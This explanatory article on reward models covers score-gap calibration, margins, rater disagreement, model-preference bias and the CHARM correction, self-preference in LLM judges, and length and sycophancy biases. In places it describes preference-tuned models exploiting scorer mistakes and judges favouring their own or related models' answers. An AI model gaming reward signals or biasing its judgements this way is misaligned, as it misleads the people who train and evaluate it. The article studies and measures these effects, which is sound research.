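Training roughly fixes the size of the gaps. Doubling the goldfish poems' scores would raise the gap to 1.6 and the forecast to 83%, which would increase the loss if only 69% of raters chose poem A. The best-fitting scale depends on the raters as well as the answers. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, the scores absorb the spread of the raters' personal biases. If two groups of raters place the same value on each poem, but one group's biases are spread twice as widely, a scorer trained on the more consistent group might learn a gap of 0.8, while one trained on the other would learn 0.4.

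Training choices also affect the scale. Longer training can widen the gaps, while softened labels like those used for GRAM limit them. If the poems' scores differ by 0.8 with one scorer and by 3 with another, the second scorer may simply have a wider scale.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn against directly comparing scores from different scorers. When they plotted several scorers together, they subtracted each one's average score on a held-out set of answers. This makes the averages equal but leaves the scales unchanged.

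Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, faced the same problem with scorers for generated images, whose scores cover different ranges. They replace each score with an expected win rate against the other $N - 1$ candidates for the same prompt:

$$R(x, y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big)$$

If a third goldfish poem scores 0.3, poem A has an expected win rate of 69% against B and 86% against the third poem, for an average of 77%. Poem B averages 52%. These averages lie between 0 and 1 for any scorer, but they are only as accurate as the forecasts behind them. If a scorer's gaps are all too wide, its win rates will be too close to 0 or 1.

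The scorer from *WildReward* shows how badly a gap can mislead someone who assumes the wrong unit. Its scores run from 1 to 4, and half of its gaps on RM-Bench, the test that varies writing style, were larger than 0.2. The logistic function turns 0.2 into a forecast of 55%, but on the pairs with gaps above 0.2 the scorer chose correctly 87% of the time. Peng and colleagues convert its gaps with a method called Platt scaling:

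$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a d + b)$$

Here $d$ is the gap, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to pairs with known labels, so the scores alone aren't enough to recover the unit.

Even with one scorer, the same score gap can mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a test in which a scorer rated 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. The relation between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. An extra half point might move an answer above most of the others on one prompt but above only a few on another.

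### How many raters agree, and how much better the answer is

Turning the logistic function around gives the gap that corresponds to a given level of agreement. If a share $p$ of raters choose the first answer, the gap of a perfectly calibrated scorer is

$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Two answers give the same correct dose, but one has a spelling mistake in the last line. If 95% of raters prefer the clean version, the gap is 2.94. Now suppose both answers are neatly written, but one gives a dangerous dose. If one rater in ten notices and the rest split evenly, 55% choose the safe answer and the gap is 0.20. The gap for the spelling mistake is almost 15 times as large, even though the dosing error could put someone in hospital.

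Both gaps predict the votes exactly, so the scorer is calibrated. Stronger agreement often reflects a larger difference in value, because people tend to agree about large differences they can see. But the gap can reflect a benefit only to the extent that raters notice and care about that benefit.

Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. Anthropic's scorers made a few confident mistakes on a separate test. The worst was on a question about how the American presidential election works. One answer admitted not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation with several errors, including a total of 270 electors instead of 538. The test counted the honest answer as better, but the scorers strongly preferred the fluent one. Bai and colleagues note that people wrote both answers, while the scorers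 had trained only on text from language models.

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the usual loss for treating all preference pairs in the same way, whatever the difference in quality. Some developers try to correct this by adding a *margin*, $m$, to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(d - m)$$

A pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of 1 has the same loss as a pair with a gap of 2 and no margin. Large margins for strong preferences therefore push the scores of those answers further apart.

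Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, asked GPT-4 to grade part of Anthropic's preference data on a four-step scale, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better" or unsure, and used the grades to set the margins. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the original test data, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. These are small gains in predicting which answer is preferred, and they don't establish that the new gaps measure benefit. If GPT-4 had overlooked the dangerous dose, the margin for that pair would have been small too.

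Qin and colleagues also propose a method that needs no grades. It uses the average gap over the pairs in the current training step as the margin for any pair whose gap is below that average. This widens the gaps without adding outside information about how much better the chosen answers are.

A margin also changes how the gap relates to rater agreement. Suppose 95% of raters choose the correctly spelled answer and every vote has a margin of 1. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of about 3.9 instead of 2.94, and the logistic function converts 3.9 to 98% agreement. A scorer trained with margins therefore needs a new conversion, such as Platt scaling, before its gaps can be read as probabilities.

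### Raters who want different things

A forecast of 69% for poem A can describe very different groups of readers. Perhaps every reader leans slightly towards A and would choose it about seven times out of ten. Or perhaps 70% of readers love strict rhyme and choose A 98% of the time, while the other 30% want concrete detail and choose B 98% of the time. In that case A's overall share is

$$0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.02 \approx 0.69$$

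The gap is 0.8 either way. The difference may not matter to someone picking one poem for an anthology, but it matters to a company that could give each reader the kind of poem they like. It also matters if the 30% are the only raters who know the subject. A gap of zero is even less informative, since it can come from two identical answers or from two answers that divide the raters into equal groups with opposite preferences.

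Anthropic's data contained a conflict like this. Crowdworkers judged some conversations by which answer was more helpful and others by which was more harmful. Scorers trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other, so the two standards must often have favoured opposite answers. Scorers trained on both kinds learned both standards, especially the larger scorers. But each answer gets only one number, so the gap doesn't show which standard decided the result.

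Good calibration doesn't rule this problem out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains that a calibration check pools all the cases with the same forecast, so errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose that, for each pair in a set, the scorer forecasts that 70% of raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. For half of the pairs 90% would, and for the other half only 50% would. The pooled share is 70%, so the scorer passes the check, although its forecast is 20 points off for every pair. Nobody can detect this error in preference data with one vote per pair.

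One remedy that Thies and colleagues cite is to train several scorers together so that their combined prediction matches how annotators actually split. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer a distribution of scores, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. Both approaches keep information that a single score loses, but training either one to reflect real disagreement would probably require several votes on the same pair.

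Bai and colleagues also found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. A scorer that perfectly predicted the crowdworkers' choices would therefore have predicted the researchers' preferences poorly.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether score gaps predicted crowdworkers' choices. They trained scorers on 65% of their data, then used the rest to compare the scorers' accuracy at each gap size with the accuracy the logistic function predicted. Scorers trained only on helpfulness judgments were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than predicted.

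Crowdworkers marked how strong each preference was, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest mark, which removed some of the hardest cases from the data. The forecasts therefore apply to raters with a definite preference and may be overconfident for close calls.

Accuracy fell as the answers improved. A later scorer chose correctly on 74% of pairs from Anthropic's initial model, 70% of pairs in which an earlier scorer had picked the best of several samples (usually 16), and 67% of pairs from models that Anthropic had trained to score well. Even a calibrated scorer should show some of this decline, because two good answers tend to have similar scores. If the gap were 1.05 on every pair, a calibrated scorer should be right 74% of the time, and if it were 0.7, 67%. But Bai and colleagues also report that calibration got worse at high scores, which they attribute to a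 lack of high-scoring answers in the training data.

Bai and colleagues turned the scores from a learned scorer into predicted ratings for versions of a language model from different stages of its training. Crowdworkers also compared these versions, and the researchers fitted ratings to their votes as Arena does. The model improved, but its human ratings rose significantly less than the scorer had predicted.

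Much of the shortfall arose because the predictions used single answers added to existing conversations, while in the human test the models being compared had also written the earlier turns. When Bai and colleagues ran the scorer on the conversations from the human test, its predictions came much closer to the human ratings. Replacing the scores with win-or-lose verdicts made little further difference. The scorer still overrated the trained models somewhat, so some of its preferences for their answers were wrong.

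Bai and colleagues also suspect that gaps don't add up over long distances. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4, which predicts that 98% of raters will choose A over C. The true figure may well be lower. For example, if 10% of raters click at random, no answer can win more than about 95% of the votes. A scorer can therefore be well calibrated for small gaps and still overestimate how often the higher-scoring answer wins when the gap is large.

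Later studies usually summarise calibration as an *expected calibration error*. They sort the forecasts into bins, find the difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.1, or 10 percentage points, for scorers built on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the smaller scorers' forecasts were close to 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. The scorers were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and tested on RewardBench, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of human votes.

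Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to half of the pairs and tested on the other half. They report an error of 2.76% for their scorer on RM-Bench and 8.81% for ArmoRM. The labels here also record which answer is correct, so "90% confident" means that the scorer picks the correct answer nine times in ten, not that nine people in ten would prefer that answer.

Thies and colleagues examined scorers on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated scorers tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two areas is a matter of degree, while a single mistake can make a calculation wrong. The size of the score gap would then be a poorer guide to whether the higher-scoring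 calculation is right.

### When a gap is a usable forecast

Within these limits, the gap is still modestly useful. If a scorer's gaps have matched people's choices on a certain kind of prompt and answer, a gap of 0.8 on another pair of that kind is a good reason to expect about 69% of similar raters to choose the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues relied on their scores this way, as long as the answers and raters were like those in the training data and the scores were within the range they had checked.

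The forecast can also show which verdicts need a second opinion, as Jev's probabilities did. On RM-Bench, Peng and colleagues could keep the half of the verdicts with the largest gaps and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. This works as long as larger gaps go with fewer mistakes, even if the gap doesn't measure how much better an answer is.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calibration is defined for one distribution of comparisons and may not hold for another. A new pair of candidate models can produce a new distribution, even with the same prompts. To address this, Anthropic kept collecting crowdworkers' votes on its latest models, added them to the old votes, and trained new scorers roughly every week.

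## How the model that wrote an answer shifts its score

A new pair of candidate models can upset a scorer's calibration if the scorer treats one model's writing more generously than the other's. One way to describe this is to split a score into the quality that human preference justifies, $q$, the free constant for the prompt, $c$, and a term for the model $m$ that wrote the answer:

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + b_m$$

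When models A and B answer the same prompt, the score gap is

$$q(x, y_A) - q(x, y_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels the prompt's constant but not the author terms. Suppose readers like two goldfish poems equally, but the scorer's author term is 1 point higher for model A. That 1-point gap raises the forecast chance that a reader prefers A's poem from 50% to 73%. The average gap over thousands of prompts is off by the same 1 point. Zhu and colleagues call this *model preference bias*. It doesn't affect which answer is chosen in best-of-n sampling from a single model, because every answer has the same author term.

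The scorer isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer, so the term $b_m$ stands for everything in model $m$'s writing that the scorer overrates or underrates. This term can differ from one subject to another. The scores alone can't determine it, because raising $b_A$ by 1 and lowering the quality of all of model A's answers by 1 leaves every score unchanged. Estimating $b_m$ therefore requires separate evidence about quality, and any errors in that evidence carry over to the estimate.

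### Average scores against Arena ratings

Zhu and colleagues used Arena ratings as their evidence about quality. They took stored answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public test of chat models, and scored them with five learned scorers of seven to eight billion parameters. They compared each candidate model's average score with its Arena rating. The 24 rated models ranged from Gemma 2B, at 990, to GPT-4o, at 1,285.

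With all five scorers, models with higher Arena ratings tended to get higher average scores. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's small Gemma 2 9B further trained on preference pairs with a method called SimPO. Its Arena rating was 1,216, 56 points below GPT-4o mini's, yet its average scores sometimes beat those of much stronger models. The prompted judge used for AlpacaEval's own leaderboard also overrated it. That judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and after an adjustment for length, the SimPO model had a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

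Zhu and colleagues then scored the answers of all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection. Preference-tuned models, mostly with around seven billion parameters, ranked far higher than expected for their size. The bias therefore seems to favour a class of models rather than a single model. Many of them have no Arena rating, however, so these results don't show how much the scorers overrate any particular one.

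### The Mismatch Degree

To measure the bias for a pair of models, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates. The expected one, $P$, comes from the Arena ratings. The scorer's own, $\hat{P}$, is the average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ over the prompts. The *Mismatch Degree* is

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\, 1 - P)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible error for that pair, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For example, a model rated 60 points below its rival has an expected win rate of 41% under Arena's formula. If the scorer gives it a win rate of 80%, the error is 39 percentage points out of a possible 59, and the Mismatch Degree is 0.66.

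This is close to a real case. Among the five scorers, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a predecessor of the Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer that did so well on RewardBench, had the highest mismatch for the SimPO model against GPT-4o mini, at 0.639. The SimPO model should have won 42% of the time, and this mismatch means the scorer gave it about 79%.

With the same scorer, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B, without the SimPO training, had a mismatch of only 0.155 against GPT-4o mini. Both versions start from the same model, so most of the overvaluation must have come from the preference tuning.

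The Mismatch Degree is an imperfect measure of favouritism. It removes the sign, so the number alone doesn't show which model the scorer overvalues. It also depends on the scale of the gaps. If every gap is too wide, there is a mismatch even when the scorer favours no model. Overly wide gaps probably don't explain the SimPO result, because stretching the gaps would normally make an expected loser lose more often, not make it win.

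Random guessing can also produce a mismatch. Zhu and colleagues had several generative judges compare the SimPO model with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. The reported mismatches imply an Arena forecast that DeepSeek-V3 would win about 71% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model acting as a judge, split its verdicts 500 to 499, for a mismatch of 0.296. That could reflect a strong bias toward the SimPO model's writing, or just guessing. Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned on preference data, shows clearer bias because it chose the SimPO model 662 times. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, chose DeepSeek-V3 762 and 783 times, much closer to the Arena forecast.

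### Correcting the bias with one number

CHARM, the correction that Zhu and colleagues propose, treats the author term as a single number and subtracts it. They sampled 20,000 prompts from a large preference dataset, had the SimPO model and GPT-4o mini answer all of them, and scored the answers. They then looked for an offset $\Delta$, added to every score of the overvalued model, that makes the scorer's average forecast match the expected win rate:

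$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^{O} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\big) \approx P$$

Here $s_i^{O}$ is the score of the overvalued model's answer to prompt $i$, and $s_i^{R}$ is the score of the reference model's answer. The answer with the higher adjusted score gets the "preferred" label, so the correction reverses only the overvalued model's narrow wins. If the offset were −1.5, a pair that the SimPO model had won by 1 point would go to GPT-4o mini, while a pair it had won by 3 points would keep its label.

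The offset only helps with the models it was fitted to. For a more general correction, Zhu and colleagues trained the scorer for one pass over the relabelled pairs, hoping to remove whatever had raised its scores for the SimPO model. As a control, they trained another copy on the same pairs with the original labels. The table gives average accuracy for all five scorers on RM-Bench, the test that varies writing style.

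| Scorer | Mismatch Degree | RM-Bench, original | Retrained, no offset | Retrained, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama) | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX (Llama) | 0.554 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM (Llama) | 0.508 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM (Qwen) | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The average gain over the original scorers is small, at 0.74 points. Part of it comes from the extra training, since RM-Mistral's average rose by the same amount without the offset. The benefit is mostly in the chat questions, where Skywork rose from 68.7% to 73.9% and its control only to 68.9%.

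BTRM, which had little bias to begin with, got slightly worse. Its control got even worse, so the extra training seems a likelier cause than the offset. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Skywork with other pairs of models and found that pairs with a higher Mismatch Degree generally produced larger gains, with a correlation of 0.75. Correcting the mismatch is of little use when it is close to zero.

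The retrained Skywork's mismatch for the original pair fell to 0.03, but this isn't independent evidence because the training aimed to reduce that mismatch. Its win rates also moved closer to the Arena forecasts for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which is more informative because neither model had been used in the correction. The retrained scorer also produced better training data. Zhu and colleagues used the original and the corrected Skywork to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then measured the share of written instructions the trained model followed. That share rose from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original scorer's labels and to 74.5% with the corrected scorer's labels.

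### What changed in the relabelled pairs

Zhu and colleagues counted a few features of style in the preferred and rejected answers, before and after the offset.

| Feature | Preferred / rejected, before | Ratio | Preferred / rejected, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 357 / 150 | 2.38 | 193 / 313 | 0.61 |
| Bold text | 16,595 / 13,313 | 1.25 | 13,961 / 15,941 | 0.87 |
| Exclamation marks | 5,541 / 4,705 | 1.17 | 5,609 / 4,635 | 1.21 |
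| Lists | 10,546 / 12,457 | 0.84 | 11,438 / 11,565 | 0.98 |
| Length | 1,842 / 1,752 | 1.05 | 1,851 / 1,742 | 1.06 |

With the offset, emoji and bold text went from being more common in the winning answers to being more common in the losing ones. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that a scorer's preference for a model is a preference for patterns in its text, most of them too subtle to list. That is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence than they look. The offset moves wins from the SimPO model to GPT-4o mini, so any feature more common in the SimPO model's answers will become rarer among the preferred answers, whether or not the scorer rewarded it.

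Length can't account for much of the model preference bias here, because the offset hardly changed the length ratio. Length was a plausible explanation because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* finds that scorers and prompted judges favour wordy and structured answers.

The ratio of 0.61 for emoji also suggests that a scorer trained on these pairs could start penalizing emoji, which it previously favored. This doesn't seem to have happened much on RM-Bench, since the corrected scorer's average scores for plain and elaborate versions of an answer were closer together than before.

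### Where the correction runs out

CHARM needs an Arena rating for both models to set a target for the offset, but people most want a learned scorer when a model is too new to have one. Corrections learned from older models may carry over, as they did for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, but someone comparing two unreleased models can't check whether they have.

Once both models have ratings, small changes in those ratings don't matter much. During the project, the SimPO model's rating rose by 62 points and GPT-4o mini's by 43, which moved the SimPO model's expected win rate against GPT-4o mini from 42% to about 45%. With the new ratings, Skywork's corrected score on RM-Bench was 71.4% instead of 71.5%.

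A single offset also describes the bias only crudely. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories and found a mismatch of 0.89 for factual questions, 0.74 for code and 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning. Fitting a separate offset to each category raised Skywork's RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%. However, some of the spread between categories may reflect real differences in quality. If the SimPO model is better at factual questions than its overall rating suggests, basing the target on that rating would mean counting the difference as bias.

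A more basic assumption is that Arena's votes correctly judge which answer is better. The correction can only remove a bias that the scorer has and the voters don't. If voters also reward confident prose that contains mistakes, the expected win rate already includes that reward, and the offset preserves it.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Skywork directly on about 55,000 individual Arena votes. Its RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.9% to 60.4%, and its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 95.9% to 71.7%. The mismatch for the overvalued SimPO model fell only to 0.459. The researchers point out that the votes include few battles with that model, whereas a rating draws on its results against every opponent. That explains why the mismatch stayed high, but not why accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy suggests that many individual votes were based on something other than correctness.

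### A lean towards the scorer's own family

The language model a scorer is built from affects its scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *RewardBench 2*, using answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They scored the answers with reward models built from Llama, Qwen, and Tulu (a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI). Scorers use different scales, so the researchers converted each scorer's eight scores for a prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks over all the prompts.

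This design doesn't require a measure of answer quality. Some of the eight models surely write better answers than others, but every scorer rates the same answers. So if Tulu-based scorers rank Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based scorers do, the quality of the answers can't be the reason.

Tulu-based scorers ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other scorers did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. Malik and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant but slight, and they plot it without giving a number for its size. It remained when they compared only scorers with the same training data. Scorers trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by a Tulu model, also favoured Tulu's answers more than scorers trained on another collection did.

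The comparison is between scorers, so it doesn't show which of them is closest to human preference. Tulu-based scorers may overrate Tulu's answers, or the others may underrate them. Either way, when a Llama model is compared with a Qwen model, a Llama-based scorer should give Llama a slightly better result than a Qwen-based scorer would. A benchmark for testing scorers could also favor those from one model family if all its answers came from that family, which is partly why Malik and colleagues drew on 20 different models.

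### Where the author term comes from

A scorer's preference for answers from its own model family can't explain the SimPO model's high scores, because that model descends from Gemma, while Zhu and colleagues' five scorers descend from Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The scores seem to reflect at least two separate effects, one inherited from the scorer's starting model and another connected with how developers tuned the candidate model.

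Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trace some of a scorer's preferences to the language model it was built on. They gave ten leading scorers questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer. Scorers built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while those built on Gemma tended to rank words about love and relationships higher. In one case, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for a Llama-based scorer and a form of "Love" for a Gemma-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The Llama and Gemma language models differ in the same way in the probabilities they assign to these words, even before being tuned for conversation.

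Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of scorers, with one from Llama and one from Gemma in each pair, using identical data and settings. On a collection of 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Training on about 100,000 pairs from another collection removed most of the difference, but scorers built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

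One-word answers differ greatly from full ones, so the connection with Malik and colleagues' result is partly guesswork. But a model's answers consist of words to which it assigns high probability. If a scorer built from the same model retains some of its bias toward those words, it will tend to score answers from related models a little higher.

Shared training data may produce a similar effect without any family connection. *When Data is the Algorithm (2025)* reports that FsfairX, one of the five scorers in the CHARM study, was trained on various preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. The paper uses FsfairX to score the answers in other preference datasets. Developers who select training data by such scores pass FsfairX's preferences on to the models they train. Those models may then get higher scores from FsfairX, and from any scorer trained on the same sources, partly because they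 have learned the same preferences.

Preference tuning makes this stronger, because it pushes a model towards whatever the labels reward. If the labels contain a mistake, such as a small undeserved bonus for bold text, the tuned model learns to exploit it. A different scorer with the same mistake will then overrate that model on almost every prompt. This is the best available explanation for the jump in Skywork's mismatch from 0.155 for the ordinary Gemma 2 9B to 0.639 for the SimPO version, though nobody has shown which mistakes the SimPO model learned to exploit.

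A scorer may also misjudge an answer because its training data contained nothing like it. The more unusual a model's style, the further the scorer has to extrapolate, and no general rule predicts whether the resulting score will be too high or too low. Prompted judges, at least, seem to favor familiar text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites an experiment by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Such a judge could give a model lower marks just because its style is less predictable.

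### Could the favoured model simply be better?

A high score is evidence of bias only if the answers don't deserve it, and the RM-Bench results suggest that the SimPO model's answers don't. Training Skywork to give the SimPO model lower scores also made it better at separating correct from incorrect answers on RM-Bench, an unrelated test, which would be odd if the original high scores had been right. This counts against the other explanation, that the SimPO model may really write better answers to AlpacaEval's prompts and that Arena's voters didn't see its strengths because they write their own prompts.

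Researchers have examined the same objection more closely for prompted judges, which can grade their own answers. If GPT-4o gives its own answers high marks, that may be *self-preference*, or GPT-4o may just be good at answering questions. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression. For one judge and one standard of quality, it amounts to

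$$\text{judge's mark} = a + \beta\, S + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{error}$$

Here $S$ is the average mark from human raters, and each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. The constant $a$ allows for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people overall. In the illustration, $a$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If two answers each get an average mark of 0.5 from people, the judge gives 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own.

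The study applied this method to 5,364 answers from nine models. The same nine models judged the answers, and three trained people rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the human ratings justified, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour other models from their families, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The effects were small in absolute terms, but most average marks fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 between two leading models would be about as large as the self-preference.

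The method assumes that the human marks measure true quality. If GPT-4o's answers have a real strength that the raters miss but GPT-4o rewards as a judge, the regression counts the difference as favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that any other preference the judge doesn't share with people, such as one for long answers, can distort the estimate. They got similar results when they replaced the human marks with marks from judges of other model families.

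On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can assess a model's preference for its own answers without relying on human taste. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

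There is a simpler explanation for that 86% than the judge favoring its own answers. A model that gets a problem wrong has probably misunderstood it, and may well accept a wrong solution from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, then having written the original answer did not affect its choice.

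In most cases, a model's preference for its own answers had little to do with having written them. On mathematics problems it had got wrong, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answer a 33% chance of being the better one, but gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54%. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted what it gave to other models' wrong answers, only 20 points remained, an estimate based on just 20 problems. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, although self-preference remained statistically significant in about half of the individual cases.

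The control also weakens the case for a proposed remedy, having judges reason at length before choosing. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. The benefit was inconsistent when measured against the replacement answers, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after reasoning.

The idea of replacing the answer also applies to learned scorers, though these methods don't carry over directly because learned scorers don't write answers. To test whether a scorer favours model A, one could collect prompts that both A and another model got wrong, then check whose wrong answers the scorer more often ranks above a correct one. A difference would suggest that A's style affects the score, because the scorer should prefer the correct answer in both cases.

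### A bias that every judge shares

Researchers can also look for favouritism without any measure of quality, by having several models judge each other's answers. *CAREBench (2026)*, a test of child-safety risks in language models' answers, does this with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Its regression on 7,489 decisions has terms for each judge's strictness, each answering model, and whether the judge and the answering model belong to the same family. Judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

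This design works for the same reason as Malik and colleagues' comparison of scorers, and it has the same limitation. If every judge overrates the same model, the regression attributes the excess to quality. Such a test would have missed the SimPO model's inflated scores among scorers that all overvalued it.

Żatuchin shows how large a shared bias can be, using data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five language models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin tested whether a model chose its own text more often than expected from that text's popularity with all five models and the chooser's general preference for model-written text. Across 21,828 choices, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.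 The experiment would very probably have detected an extra preference of 5 points.

The shared preference was far bigger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, and the competing descriptions were written by people rather than by another model. Even so, the error is visible only when the models' choices are compared with people's, because all five models favored GPT-4's writing.

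## Length, formatting and other surface features

Some of the features that scorers overrate are easy to name and count, such as length, lists or a confident tone. Scorers learn these preferences from their training pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which many open scorers are trained on. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

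Suppose a scorer had nothing to go on except whether an answer was structured. Its training loss would be lowest if structure added this many points to the score:

$$\ln \frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

The annotators may have chosen those answers for their content, and the layout may have been incidental, but the training loss is the same either way. A scorer that assessed content perfectly would gain nothing from layout. Real scorers assess it imperfectly, so they partly use layout as a proxy for what they can't assess.

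A scorer's bonus for length does the most damage in comparisons between different models, because their typical answer lengths differ so much. On AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 2,049 characters, while those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

### Changing one feature at a time

Ordinary training pairs can't show how much the scorer rewards length itself, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore used pairs that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For a question about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer might mention visceral fat and inflammation, while the vague version says that exercise helps with weight and general health.

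To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Both texts in the pair are rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

Four scorers trained on the Skywork collection disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. For structure they disagreed on only 12.6%, because people liked the structured versions about as often as the scorers did. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the scorers were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

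Not all newer scorers favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scorers on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one, and then with a padded version of the correct one nearly three times as long. A scorer from 2023 picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, including versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, picked it less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Whether wordiness helps a candidate model can therefore depend on the scorer.

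All five scorers still favoured confident wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also preferred a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user had suggested it, on questions they otherwise got right.

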